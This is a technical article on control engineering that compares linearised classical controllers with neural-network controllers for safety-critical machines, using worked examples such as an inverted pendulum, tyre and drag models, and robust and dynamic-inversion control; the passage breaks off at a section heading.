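# Neural-network controllers in safety-critical engineering: when they outperform linearised classical models, and what safety then requires

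## Feedback control and the linear approximation

Control engineering makes machines behave as intended by measuring what they do and correcting it while they run. Autopilots, car brakes, power stations and walking robots all depend on it. Engineers usually derive the correcting rule from a mathematical model of the machine, often simplified to a linear one that holds near a single operating condition. A newer approach uses a neural network for some or all of the job. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which an optimisation procedure sets using data or simulated trials. Networks control better than the derived rules in some tasks, but the usual safety proofs start from the model, which matters most for machines that can kill people when they fail.

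### Plant, controller and closed loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*, whether it is an aircraft, a reactor or a robot leg. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements and goals into *commands*, the signals that drive the plant's motors, valves or control surfaces. The *state* of the plant is a set of variables that is enough to predict its future motion once the commands and outside forces are known. For a planet, these variables are its current position and velocity, and its earlier path is not needed.

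*Feedback* exists when two systems each influence the other. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) gives the steam engine's centrifugal governor as an early engineered example. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls move apart and a linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine and lets the balls drop back. The engine (the *plant*) and the governor (the *controller*) together form a *closed loop*. The governor kept the speed roughly constant under different loads, without anyone having to predict the load. However, a correction that is too strong or too late can increase the error it is meant to remove, causing the loop to oscillate or diverge. Feedback also passes sensor noise into the plant.

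A closed loop is *stable* at its target if, for any chosen distance, it stays within that distance of the target whenever it starts close enough. It is *asymptotically stable* if it also converges to the target. From here on, "stabilise" means "make asymptotically stable".

A function is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) gives the example of brake control in a car. Stability and safety overlap but are not the same. In the survey's example, an oven's components are damaged above 400 °F, so a controller that exceeds 400 °F before settling at 200 °F is stable but unsafe. But for a two-wheeled balancing vehicle such as a Segway, instability is itself the hazard, because the rider falls off.

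### From the full equation to the linear one

A model of the plant expresses how fast the state changes, given the present state and the present command:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x stands for the list of state variables, u for the list of commands, and f for whatever the physics supplies: sines of joint angles, drag that grows with the square of speed, the torque curve of an engine. Such equations rarely have a solution that anyone can write down. Engineers therefore pick an *operating point*, a steady condition at which f is zero, so that the plant would stay there if nothing disturbed it. They measure x and u as deviations from that point and keep only the first-order terms of f:

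dx/dt = Ax + Bu

A and B are matrices of the derivatives of f at the operating point. A contains the derivatives with respect to the state, which show how a small change in each state variable alters the rates of change. B does the same for small changes in the command. The model that uses A and B in place of f is called the *linearised model*.

Cruise control is a convenient first example because A and B are single numbers. For a car in fourth gear at 25 metres per second on a level road, Åström and Murray calculate A = −0.0101 and B = 1.32. If the car is going 1 m/s too fast and the throttle is left unchanged, it slows by about 0.01 m/s every second. Opening the throttle by a further tenth of its range adds about 0.13 m/s². The full equation includes an engine curve, rolling friction and air drag. Yet when Åström and Murray simulated a car on cruise control climbing a 4-degree slope, the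 linear and full models gave nearly the same speeds, because the controller held the car close to its set speed, where the approximation is good. Feedback designed on the linear model thus keeps the plant in the range where that model is accurate.

Linear models also have mathematical advantages over non-linear ones, mainly *superposition*: the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Any signal is a sum of simple waves, so an engineer who knows how the plant responds to waves of every frequency can work out its response to any signal.

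Engineers can also check a linear system's stability by calculation. Its free motion is built from terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where the numbers λ are the *eigenvalues* of A. The system is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. If the controller applies u = −Kx, where K is a matrix of fixed gains, the same test applies to A − BK. Engineers can then compute *stability margins*, which measure how much the loop's gain could change, or how much delay could be added, before the system loses stability.

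The test carries over only partly to the real, non-linear plant. If all the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop have negative real parts, the full system is asymptotically stable for initial states sufficiently close to the operating point, but the theorem does not specify how close.

### Two standard controllers

The commonest controller in industry needs hardly any model to run. A *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) controller takes the error e, the gap between the desired and the measured value, and adds up three corrections:

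u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt

The proportional term responds to the present error. Alone, it often leaves a lasting offset, because when a plant needs a steady input to stay at its target, the proportional term supplies that input only while some error remains. The integral term accumulates past error and keeps adjusting the input until the offset is gone. The derivative term extrapolates the error a short way into the future, which damps the motion. Åström and Murray cite an estimate that PID controllers solve more than 95% of industrial control problems, though many of these controllers omit the derivative term. Engineers tune the three gains from a model or by trial on the plant.

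The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) leans on the model much more heavily. The designer writes down a cost that adds the squared deviation of the state to the squared effort of the command, and weights each according to taste:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

For a linear plant, the command that minimises J follows a fixed linear law, u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹BᵀP. The matrix P comes from the algebraic Riccati equation, PA + AᵀP − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0, which standard software solves quickly. Increasing R relative to Q makes the commands gentler and the response slower. The designer chooses these weights to reflect the priorities of the application, instead of guessing the gains directly. The resulting law is optimal for the linearised model, but not necessarily for the actual plant.

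### A worked example: the inverted pendulum

Take a 1 kg mass on a weightless rod 1 metre long, with a frictionless pivot at the bottom and a motor at the pivot. Let θ be the angle from upright in radians, ω the angular speed and u the motor torque in newton-metres. Gravity pulls the mass away from upright with a torque of 9.81 sin θ, so

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = 9.81 sin θ + u

The operating point is upright, at rest, with no torque. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ, so the linearised model replaces sin θ with θ. The matrix A then has the rows (0, 1) and (9.81, 0), and B is the column (0, 1). The eigenvalues of A are +3.13 and −3.13. The positive eigenvalue corresponds to falling over. In the linear model, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 11 degrees after one second.

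The error of the approximation grows quickly with the angle:

| Angle from upright | True gravity torque (N·m) | Torque in the linear model (N·m) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.70 | 1.71 | 0.5% |
| 30° | 4.91 | 5.14 | 5% |
| 60° | 8.50 | 10.27 | 21% |
| 90° | 9.81 | 15.41 | 57% |

For an LQR with all weights equal to one, the Riccati equation gives the control law u = −19.7θ − 6.35ω. The first term acts like a spring pulling towards upright, and the second adds damping. The eigenvalues move to −2.7 and −3.6, so the linearised loop is stable. Its margins are comfortable, since it would remain stable if the torque fell to about half of the commanded value or rose without limit, and it would tolerate a delay of up to about 0.19 seconds.

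What happens at 90 degrees, where the model is wrong by more than half? If the motor can supply any torque, the law still works, and not only at 90 degrees but from every angle and speed. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target and that the motion can only run down. Write the law as u = −kθ − dω and take

V = ½ω² + ½kθ² − 9.81(1 − cos θ)

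If k is greater than 9.81, V is positive except when the pendulum is upright and at rest. Differentiating V along the motion, using the full equation with its sine, cancels the gravity terms and leaves dV/dt = −dω², so V falls whenever the pendulum moves. The pendulum can stay at rest only where kθ = 9.81 sin θ. With k above 9.81, this is true only at upright, so every motion ends there.

A controller designed from a wrong model can therefore still work, depending on which way the model is wrong. For the pendulum, sin θ is never larger than θ in magnitude, so the linear model overstates the torque the controller has to overcome, and the extra corrective torque does not harm stability. When a magnet holds up a steel ball, however, its attraction rises more than proportionally as the gap closes, so gains that suffice for small deviations can be too weak for large ones. Although the pendulum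 returns to upright, it does not move as the linear model predicts. At rest at 90 degrees, the net torque towards upright is about 21 N·m, compared with the predicted 15 N·m, and the controller can no longer be claimed to be optimal.

### The same pendulum with a weaker motor

When the pendulum hangs straight down, the control law above gives a torque of 62 N·m, more than six times the largest torque gravity can exert. If the motor can deliver at most 4.9 N·m, half of that largest gravity torque, no controller can hold the pendulum still at any angle between 30 and 150 degrees from upright, because gravity's torque is proportional to the sine of that angle and sin 30° is one half.

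The linear law now *saturates*, meaning that the motor gives 4.9 N·m whenever the law prescribes more. If the pendulum starts at rest, hanging down, the law keeps prescribing full torque towards upright, because the angle from upright is so large that the damping term makes no difference. (A damping gain several times larger would begin to reduce the torque.) The mass rises until the motor's work equals the gain in potential energy, which happens when 1 − cos φ = φ/2, where φ is the angle from hanging in radians. The pendulum therefore stops at about 64 degrees and swings back down against the motor, which removes all the energy it added on the way up. Without friction, this cycle repeats forever. With a little friction, the pendulum comes to rest 30 degrees from the bottom, with the motor still applying full torque.

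A person on a playground swing intuitively solves this problem by pushing with the motion. Åström and Furuta (1996) turned this idea into a control law in *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control*. Their law controls the pendulum's energy instead of its angle, driving the energy to the value it has when the pendulum stands upright at rest. A motor at the pivot delivers power equal to torque times angular speed, so energy rises fastest when the torque is at its maximum and acts in the direction the pendulum is already moving.

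The hanging pendulum needs 19.6 joules to reach the top. The weak motor's first push lifts it 64 degrees and supplies 5.4 joules, exactly as under the linear law. At the turning point the energy law reverses the torque, so the motor drives the pendulum down through the bottom and up the other side. By 102 degrees from hanging, the motor has supplied the remaining 14.2 joules. It then switches off, and the pendulum coasts towards the top. Once the pendulum is within, say, 20 degrees of upright and moving slowly, the linear law takes over and catches it. This takes two swings, whereas the linear law alone could not raise the pendulum to the top with this motor in any number of swings.

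In the original version, a moving pivot drives the pendulum and the limit is on the pivot's acceleration, so the thresholds differ. Åström and Furuta found that one swing suffices if the pivot can accelerate at 4/3 of gravity. Two swings need 0.58 of gravity, five need 0.24 and ten need 0.13. They also compared the law with the fastest possible swing-up. When the pivot can accelerate at five times gravity, the fastest strategy overshoots the required energy by more than 200% and must remove the surplus at the last moment, which makes it sensitive to errors in the model. They advised aiming for 10 to 20% too much energy and catching the pendulum near the top.

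The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which a closed loop returns to its target. With unlimited torque, the linear law's region is the whole state space. With the weak motor, the region is smaller, and a pendulum released at rest recovers only from leans of less than 30 degrees. The region includes speeds as well as angles, so a pendulum already moving towards upright can lean further and still be inside it. The linear law can therefore catch the pendulum as it swings up, and the energy law only has to bring the state into the region.

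The linearised model alone could not have revealed this, since its eigenvalues are the same for the weak motor and the strong one. El Mabsout writes that a Lyapunov argument guarantees that a PID controller rights an inverted pendulum from any starting angle, but this relies on the unstated assumption that the motor has torque to spare. Regions of attraction are hard to compute in general. A Lyapunov function V gives a safe estimate, because any bowl-shaped region in which V keeps falling must lie inside the region of attraction, but the estimate can be far too small.

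### The argument for neural controllers

The pendulum is unusual in that one line of mathematics describes it almost completely. For most machines of practical interest the case for a *learned controller*, one in which a neural network sets or changes the commands, goes like this:

1. Complete models of physical plants are rarely available.
2. Controllers built on linearised models lose performance away from the operating point.
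3. Neural networks can learn what the model omits.
4. So they control better there.
5. Since the proof of safety rested on the model, a loop with a network in it needs other evidence of safety.

El Mabsout notes in his survey that defining a model remains an open problem for many complex systems, and that existing models may take too much computing to be practical. Learned controllers can improve from experience without a prior model, but verification requires a model accurate enough to support guarantees.

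The "so" in the fourth claim is the weakest step in the argument. A network's ability to represent the missing forces doesn't show that training will find them, or that the resulting control loop will outperform the best alternative, which is often not a single linear law. The linear controller failed to swing up the pendulum although the equation was complete and the torque limit known. The task needed a better control law, which Åström and Furuta derived by hand from the non-linear equation. Engineers can also switch between sets of gains as conditions change, which is called gain scheduling. If a network outperforms one linearised controller far from its operating point, this could therefore mean either that the network learned something no classical design could have used, or that it was compared with the wrong classical design.

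The fifth claim needs care for a different reason. Classical controllers come with a proof about an equation, and the claim can suggest that the proof is about the machine. The Lyapunov argument above was correct for every angle and speed in its equation, but the equation left out one fact about the motor. Accounting for that fact reduced the guarantee from the whole state space to a small part of it.

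## Why complete models of physical systems are hard to obtain

The pendulum's equation omits the torque limit, a single number on the motor's data sheet. Models of most machines omit more than that, and some of the missing quantities change while the machine runs.

A *complete model* of a plant would predict its motion to within measurement error for every state, command and outside condition that the plant will meet in service, so whether a model is complete depends on how the plant will be used. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a paper on keeping ground vehicles inside a virtual fence, cites comparisons in which *low-order* models of a car, which have few state variables, work well mainly at limited sideways acceleration. Such a model may be sufficient for motorway cruising but fail in an emergency swerve. *Model error* is the difference between what a model predicts and what the plant does.

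### Where model error comes from

It helps to write the plant's true behaviour as the model plus whatever the model lacks:

dx/dt = f(x, u, θ) + Δ + d

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, Δ for missing dynamics, and d for outside disturbances such as gusts. The engineer may have the wrong values for θ, and the true values may drift as the plant ages. The function f may also change abruptly when the plant touches something or the flow around it separates. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives a similar classification, in which the missing dynamics include some that engineers know about but leave out to keep the computation simple.

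Car tyres show how hard a model's parameters can be to determine. A tyre's sideways force depends on its *slip angle*, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. At small angles the force rises almost in proportion to the angle, so a linear model works. Past a peak, the force falls and the car starts to drift, as *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) describes. Engineers often use Pacejka's "Magic Formula", which reproduces this curve with four fitted numbers for its stiffness, shape, peak and curvature. These numbers hold for the conditions of the fit and change with road friction, a problem that *Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2022) raises for cars on unfamiliar surfaces. The car model in *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics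 from Partial Measurements* (2026), which combines tyre formulas for both axles with a drivetrain model, has 16 unknown physical parameters.

Better parameters don't help if a model's formula leaves out relevant dynamics. In *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting*, Broadbent, Weber and colleagues (2024) replaced a physics-based model of the front tyres with a neural network on a full-scale drifting car. When the car braked with its front wheels, it followed its path much better with the network than with the physics-based model, which suggests that the network captured dynamics the physical model lacked.

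Robot gearboxes have the same problem. Humanoid robots often use harmonic drives, compact gears with a high reduction ratio, and friction in them consumes a large part of the motor's torque. *UKF-Based Sensor Fusion for Joint-Torque Sensorless Humanoid Robots* (2024) approximates that friction with three coefficients:

τ = k₀ tanh(k₁ω) + k₂ω

Here ω is the joint's speed, the tanh term represents dry friction, which is nearly constant once the joint moves, and the last term represents viscous drag. The formula omits the extra force needed to start a joint from rest and the *Stribeck effect*, a fall in friction as a slow joint begins to speed up. *Learning-based adaption of robotic friction models* (2023) includes both, along with the load on the joint and an internal state that makes friction depend on recent motion. Friction in these drives also depends strongly on temperature, which robots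 may not measure directly. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (2026) covers ways to estimate it.

A drone flying in wind is subject to both dynamics that are hard to model and outside disturbances. Each rotor pushes air downwards, and this air interacts with the wind, the other rotors and the drone's body. The resulting force depends on how the airflow developed over the preceding moments, so the drone's position, velocity and tilt do not fully describe the system's state. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi et al., 2022) reports that simple linear or quadratic drag formulas capture these effects only partly and do not extend to external wind. No model of the drone can predict the next gust, which is an outside disturbance.

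Contact is the clearest example of an abrupt change. Stopping a 1 kg robot foot that lands at 1 m/s within 5 milliseconds takes an average force of 200 N, about twenty times the foot's weight. A model linearised while the foot is in the air does not include this force. At that speed, a 1 cm error in the estimated height of the ground makes the impact come 10 milliseconds earlier or later than predicted, which is twice as long as the impact itself.

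A wing *stalls* when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The flow separates from the wing's upper surface, and lift begins to fall. Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *HiLiftAeroML*, simulated an airliner with 180 settings of its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the edges of the wing, at ten angles of attack from 4 to 22 degrees. The wing stalled within that range at every setting, at 16 degrees for 100 of them and at 14 degrees for 44. A single stall angle would therefore be wrong for many settings of the same aircraft.

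Wear and dirt change a plant more slowly. Suppose a reaction in a stirred chemical reactor gives off 100 kW at 350 K and is cooled through 20 m² of wall. The clean wall passes 500 watts per square metre for each kelvin of temperature difference, so each extra kelvin in the tank increases cooling by 10 kW. If the reaction speeds up by 7.9% per kelvin (an activation energy of 80 kJ per mole), the same kelvin adds only 7.9 kW of heat, and a small rise in temperature dies away. Deposits then build up on the wall and add a thermal resistance of 0.001 m²K/W. The wall now passes only 333 watts per square metre per kelvin, so an extra kelvin increases cooling by 6.7 kW but still adds 7.9 kW of heat. With the coolant at a fixed temperature, a small rise therefore keeps growing. (The calculation ignores the consumption of reactants and the heat that leaves with the product.) The deposits have made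 a stable operating point unstable, so the model that was accurate for the clean plant no longer describes it.

### Known equations that take too long to solve

For the drone and the wing, physicists have long known the governing equations. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, but solving them for turbulent flow takes a great deal of computation because the flow contains eddies of many sizes. The range of sizes widens with the *Reynolds number*, which is speed times length divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity.

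*Direct numerical simulation* computes every eddy in a flow. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, estimated how much computation this takes for flow along a flat plate. The number of grid points grows as the Reynolds number to the power 2.05, because smaller eddies need a finer grid, and the number of time steps grows as the power 0.86. Total computation therefore grows as the power 2.91, so a tenfold increase in Reynolds number multiplies it by about 800.

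Methods that need less computation give up detail. *Wall-modelled large-eddy simulation* computes only the large eddies and approximates the rest, including the flow next to the surface. A tenfold increase in Reynolds number multiplies the computation it needs by about 14. In *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem*, Li, Kunz and colleagues (2026) still consider it too computationally demanding for routine industrial work at a Reynolds number of about one billion. *Reynolds-averaged* methods compute only the average flow. Li, Kunz and colleagues estimate that the computation these methods need grows only with the logarithm of the Reynolds number, but accuracy suffers where the flow separates strongly. The method that needs less computation is therefore least reliable near stall, where a linearised model also fails.

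These methods are far too slow to use inside a control loop. NASA (2019) simulated the flow around a small quadcopter with 568 million grid cells, using hundreds of processor cores. The predicted average thrust was within 1% of the measured value, but simulating 30 turns of the rotors took up to 125 hours. The rotors spin 133 to 165 times per second, so 30 turns cover about 0.2 seconds of flight. A quadcopter's controller typically updates its commands about 100 times per second, and simulating the time between two updates would take about six hours.

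That simulation was meant to predict noise, and a controller could work with less detail. But the steady-flow calculations that NASA ran for its X-57 electric aircraft took 16 hours on 1,200 cores for each flight condition. Engineers therefore run such calculations in advance and store the results. NASA had completed 800 cases for the X-57's flight simulator and planned more than 2,000 others. The codes it used had predicted forces to within 8% of experiments. A controller can look up results in a table of steady cases immediately, but the table doesn't show how the flow changes over time.

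A neural network can replace the table, but someone still has to generate its training data. The simulations by Ashton and colleagues ran on 32 graphics processors (GPUs), and the median case used 351 GPU-hours, or about 11 hours of elapsed time. The median rose from 150 GPU-hours at an angle of attack of 4 degrees to 559 at 22 degrees, because separated flow takes longer to average. Together, the simulations used about 836,000 GPU-hours. The trained networks computed the pressure over the whole surface of an aircraft in four to six minutes on one GPU, which saves a designer a lot of time but is far too slow for a control loop.

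### What data from a narrow range cannot settle

If computing the forces takes too long, an engineer can measure them and fit a formula. But the measurements may not contain enough information to determine the formula's parameters. A parameter is *identifiable* from a set of data if a different value would have produced noticeably different data.

Suppose the true drag on a vehicle at speed v, in metres per second, is 0.2v + 0.05v² newtons. An engineer who has tested it only up to 2 m/s fits the straight line 0.3v. The fit looks excellent, since it is never more than 0.05 N wrong in that range. At 12 m/s it predicts 3.6 N, while the true drag is 9.6 N. A third formula, 0.4v − 0.05v², also stays within 0.05 N of the line up to 2 m/s:

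| Speed (m/s) | True drag (N) | 0.3v (N) | 0.4v − 0.05v² (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 9.60 | 3.60 | −2.40 |

A force sensor with a possible error of 0.1 N cannot rule out any of the three, even though the last one predicts that drag at 12 m/s would push the vehicle forwards. Averaging many readings would reduce random noise, and an engineer who knew that drag was a linear plus a quadratic term could then recover both coefficients. The engineer would have to know that form from physics, because a further term could be too small to notice in the low-speed data. A term of 0.001v³, for example, would add only 0.008 N at 2 m/s but 1.7 N at 12 m/s.

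A neural network fitted to the same low-speed data is no better justified at 12 m/s, where its prediction depends mainly on how it is built. A network made of straight-line pieces, with no bend beyond 2 m/s, continues at the slope it had at that speed. Even if it matched the true curve perfectly up to 2 m/s, it would predict 4.6 N at 12 m/s. A network built from tanh functions, which flatten out for large inputs, eventually levels off at a constant force.

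Ashton and colleagues observed this kind of failure with airliner data. They trained two networks on angles of attack up to 12 degrees and tested them at 14 degrees and above, where the flow had separated. They scored the predicted lift with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The networks scored −2.9 and −18.3, whereas both scored 0.99 when trained on data from the whole range of angles. R² also stayed at about 0.99 when they instead withheld the most extreme flap and slat settings, where the flow kept the same character. Each score comes from a single training run, but the differences are very large.

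Known physics can fill some of the gaps in the data. Li and colleagues used a neural network to correct a Reynolds-averaged model of flow over a row of hills. They trained one version without constraints and required another to satisfy the *law of the wall*, a well-established velocity profile near solid surfaces. The two versions performed almost equally well at the training Reynolds number of 5,600, so the fit to the training data gave almost no indication of which would be more reliable elsewhere. As the Reynolds number rose to 37,000, the error of the unconstrained version grew, while that of the constrained version stayed nearly constant.

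Good control makes the shortage of data worse, because a controller that holds a plant steady produces little data on how the plant behaves in other conditions. This is a problem for adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters during operation. O'Connell and colleagues note that the strongest stability guarantees for these controllers often require *persistent excitation*, which is motion varied enough to keep providing information about every coefficient. An engineer can create it by deliberately disturbing the planned motion, but the plant then follows its target less accurately. In a safety-critical plant, the states that would provide the most information may also be dangerous, as when an airliner has to stall to produce flight data on its behaviour after a stall.

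### How good a model does feedback need?

Control engineers can fairly reply that they do not need a complete model, only one good enough for feedback to correct the remaining error. In the drag example, a controller that relies on the bad fit alone applies 3.6 N to hold 12 m/s, and the vehicle settles at 6.7 m/s. Adding 10 N for every metre per second of shortfall brings it to 11.5 m/s, and an integral term removes the rest of the error with no change to the drag model. Feedback can make the fouled reactor stable again just as easily, at least if the cooling system responds quickly, by lowering the coolant temperature by 0.2 K for every kelvin of overheating.

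The same approach works for fluids. *Modelling for Robust Feedback Control of Fluid Flows* (2015) pairs a simple linear model with a set of possible errors wide enough to cover the difference between the model and the real flow. A model is *good enough* if a single controller keeps the closed loop stable, and its errors within the required limits, for every plant that the engineer cannot rule out. The scarcity of complete models is therefore not by itself an argument against classical control. But the engineer needs to know the size and kind of the model's possible errors, and *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) warns that designers often meet uncertainties they had not foreseen.

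Some plants fail the test because the actuator is too weak. If the vehicle's motor can supply at most 8 N, the linear drag model predicts a top speed of 27 m/s. With this limit, the real top speed is 10.8 m/s, and no feedback controller can raise it.

In other plants the effect of a command reverses. Raising an aircraft's nose increases lift before stall but reduces it afterwards. A tyre's sideways force grows with slip angle up to a peak, then falls. Past these points, a controller that relies on the earlier relationship increases the error, and a higher gain increases it further.

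Where the error enters also matters. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) explains, for heavy machinery, that feedback can cancel a *matched disturbance* directly because it enters through the same channel as the command. A sideways gust on a quadcopter is not matched, since the drone has to tilt before its rotors can push back. Delay also makes errors harder to cancel. Some drone controllers estimate the unmodelled force directly from the drone's motion, with no model of the air, but O'Connell and colleagues found that the lag in this estimate limits them on fast manoeuvres and in strong wind.

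Mathematicians have worked out exact limits on how much uncertainty feedback can handle in a few simple cases. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys results for a plant with one state variable y, whose next value is f(y) plus the command plus bounded noise. The function f is unknown except for a bound L on how steep it can be over long distances. If L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, some feedback law keeps the state bounded for every such f. If L is at or above that value, every feedback law fails for some f. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) extends the result to networks of connected plants, where stronger connections lower the limit.

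The time between measurements also limits how much uncertainty a controller can handle. In Guo's continuous-time version, the unknown dynamics change the state at a rate of at most L times its size, plus a constant, and the controller updates its command every h seconds. A single control law can stabilise every system in this class if Lh is below 1.39, and no law can if Lh is above 7.53. The survey leaves the range between them open. For L = 10 per second, updating every 0.13 seconds is fast enough, but with updates every 0.8 seconds, any control law will fail to stabilise at least one system in the class.

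Feedback can fail to stabilise a plant when a force grows quickly with the state, even if only one number in the model is unknown. Suppose the engineer knows the shape of the force f but not its scale. If f grows more slowly than the fourth power of the state, a controller can estimate the scale from past data and stabilise the plant. If f grows as the fourth power or faster, any feedback law has some chance of letting the state grow without bound, because random noise leaves a small error in even the best estimate and the force multiplies that error at each step.

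A similar limit applies to abrupt changes. Guo considers a plant that switches at random between two modes, multiplying its state by A₁ in one and A₂ in the other, when the controller cannot observe which mode is active. If the plant switches with probability p at each step, feedback can stabilise it only when (A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) is below 1. The two multipliers must therefore differ by less than 2 if the plant switches half the time, but can differ by up to 10 if it switches once in a hundred steps.

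These theorems concern one-variable plants and, where f is unknown, the worst function in the class, so they do not give thresholds for a real aircraft or reactor. They apply to every rule that computes commands from past measurements, including a neural network, so training cannot raise the limit for the whole class of plants. It can still make a network perform well on plants that resemble its training data.

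## What classical control achieves without a complete model

Engineers can cover a plant's range with many linearised models instead of one, design for a set of possible plants, cancel the non-linear forces, plan ahead within limits, or let the controller tune itself. Each method needs different knowledge of the plant. A fair trial of a neural network compares it with whichever method suits the task.

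### Many linear controllers in place of one

*Gain scheduling* divides the operating range among several linear controllers. For an aircraft, the engineer picks a grid of speeds and altitudes, linearises the plant at each grid point and tunes a set of gains there. In flight, the control computer measures speed and altitude and interpolates between the stored gains. The method needs a linear model at every grid point. The variables that define the grid, called *scheduling variables*, must be measurable by sensors and must determine how the plant responds. The grid grows quickly as variables are added. Ten values each of speed, altitude, angle of attack and fuel load give 10,000 points.

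The eigenvalue test at each grid point proves stability near that point for as long as the scheduling variables stay constant. A loop that is stable at every fixed setting can still become unstable while the setting changes. Suppose the controller makes a 1 kg mass behave as if it were on a spring, with a stiffness of 9 N/m at one grid point and 1 N/m at another, and light damping of 0.2 N per m/s at both. With either setting alone, the mass returns to its target. But suppose the stiff setting applies whenever the mass moves towards the target and the soft one whenever it moves away. The stiff spring brings the mass to the target at high speed, and the soft one takes a long distance to stop it, so each half-swing ends about 2.5 times as far out as the last. This can happen when the motion changes the scheduling variable, as pitching changes an aircraft's angle of attack.

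Engineers therefore prefer scheduling variables that change slowly compared with the loop. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, proved that a scheduled controller with an adaptive part keeps the state bounded, but only if its commands vary slowly enough. *Linear parameter-varying* control computes the whole schedule at once and can include a limit on how fast the scheduling variables change, so that the proof also covers the transitions. It still needs a model that gives A and B for every value of those variables.

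### Optimal controllers without margins

A schedule of linear models doesn't help if each model is slightly wrong at its own operating point. The LQR tolerates one such error well, a command that acts more strongly or weakly than the model predicts. Its wide margin for this error on the pendulum holds for every linear plant with one command and sensors on every state variable.

Few machines have sensors on every state variable. Engineers usually estimate the unmeasured ones with a *Kalman filter*, which runs the model alongside the plant and corrects the model's state whenever its predicted measurements differ from the real ones. An LQR that uses these estimates is optimal for a linear plant with random noise of a known size. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

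His counterexample has only two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + u

For one choice of weights and noise levels, all the gains in the controller and the filter equal 10. If sensors measure both variables, x₁ and x₂, the loop is stable as long as the command has more than a fifth of its intended effect. If a sensor measures only x₁ and the filter estimates x₂, the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is more than 1% stronger than the model assumes, or about 7% weaker. The filter uses the model to predict what each command did, so an error in the modelled actuator strength corrupts the estimate as well as the response. Larger weights and noise levels shrink the 1% and 7% margins towards zero.

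### Robust control

*Robust control* makes the possible error part of the design problem. The engineer specifies a nominal model and a limit w(ω) on the model's relative error at each frequency ω. The controller must then stabilise every plant within those limits. The main tool is the *small-gain condition*:

|T(ω)| × w(ω) < 1 at every frequency

T is the nominal closed loop's response from the target to the output. An error in the model makes the actual output differ from the predicted one. The loop feeds this difference back into the command, and the changed command excites the error again. If the signal shrinks on each pass around the loop, the disturbance dies out. This condition assumes that the missing dynamics are stable on their own.

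A simple example is a vehicle whose speed changes at a rate equal to the command, where the command is k times the shortfall in speed. If the actuator may respond up to 0.1 seconds late, a model without the delay has a relative error of at most 0.1ω at frequency ω, and the small-gain condition holds for k below 10 per second. If the delay could be 0.2 seconds, k has to stay below 5, and the loop takes twice as long to correct an error, even if the actual delay is zero.

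The condition can also rule out values of k that are safe for the actual plant. A pure delay of 0.1 seconds destabilises this loop only when k reaches 15.7, but the condition also covers every other error of the same size, and some of those cause instability when k is just above 10. An engineer who can describe the error more precisely can recover some of the lost speed, but if the error limit is set too low, the proof does not apply to the machine. The method treats a strongly non-linear plant as a linear one with a very large error, so there may be no controller that satisfies the condition.

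### Cancelling the non-linear forces

If engineers have a good non-linear model, they can use it to cancel the forces it describes. Control theorists call this *feedback linearisation*, and in aviation it usually goes by the name *non-linear dynamic inversion*. Suppose an aircraft's pitch rate q obeys

dq/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is the pitch acceleration from the air flowing over the aircraft, u is the deflection of the elevator, and g is the acceleration that each degree of deflection adds. A simple linear law first calculates the acceleration v that the aircraft should have. The controller then solves the equation for the deflection that produces it, using the model's values f̂ and ĝ:

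u = (v − f̂(x)) / ĝ(x)

If the model is exact, dq/dt equals v, and the aircraft responds the same way at every speed and altitude without a grid of gains. If f̂ is wrong, the error acts as an unexpected acceleration that the linear law has to correct. The method fails where g is close to zero, because the formula then gives enormous deflections. It can also fail on variables that first move in the wrong direction. Raising an aircraft's nose pushes its tail down, so the aircraft sinks briefly before it climbs, and a controller that inverts this response exactly needs ever larger deflections.

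*Incremental non-linear dynamic inversion* (INDI) replaces the model of f with a measurement. Between two updates a few milliseconds apart, f hardly changes, so nearly all of the change in acceleration comes from the change in deflection. The controller measures the present acceleration a and adjusts the previous deflection:

u_new = u_old + (v − a) / ĝ

This law needs only ĝ, and a rough estimate is enough. Let r be the true g divided by ĝ. If the actuator is fast, each update multiplies the remaining acceleration error by 1 − r, so the error shrinks towards zero for any r between 0 and 2.

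In exchange, INDI needs sensors with little delay. If the acceleration reading is one update old, the upper limit on r falls from 2 to 1, and even a controller with a perfect ĝ is at the limit of stability. Designers avoid this by delaying u_old by the same amount, so that it and the acceleration reading refer to the same instant. There is no similar fix when g changes sign, as it can for lift after a stall, because r is then negative and every update increases the error.

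### Planning within limits

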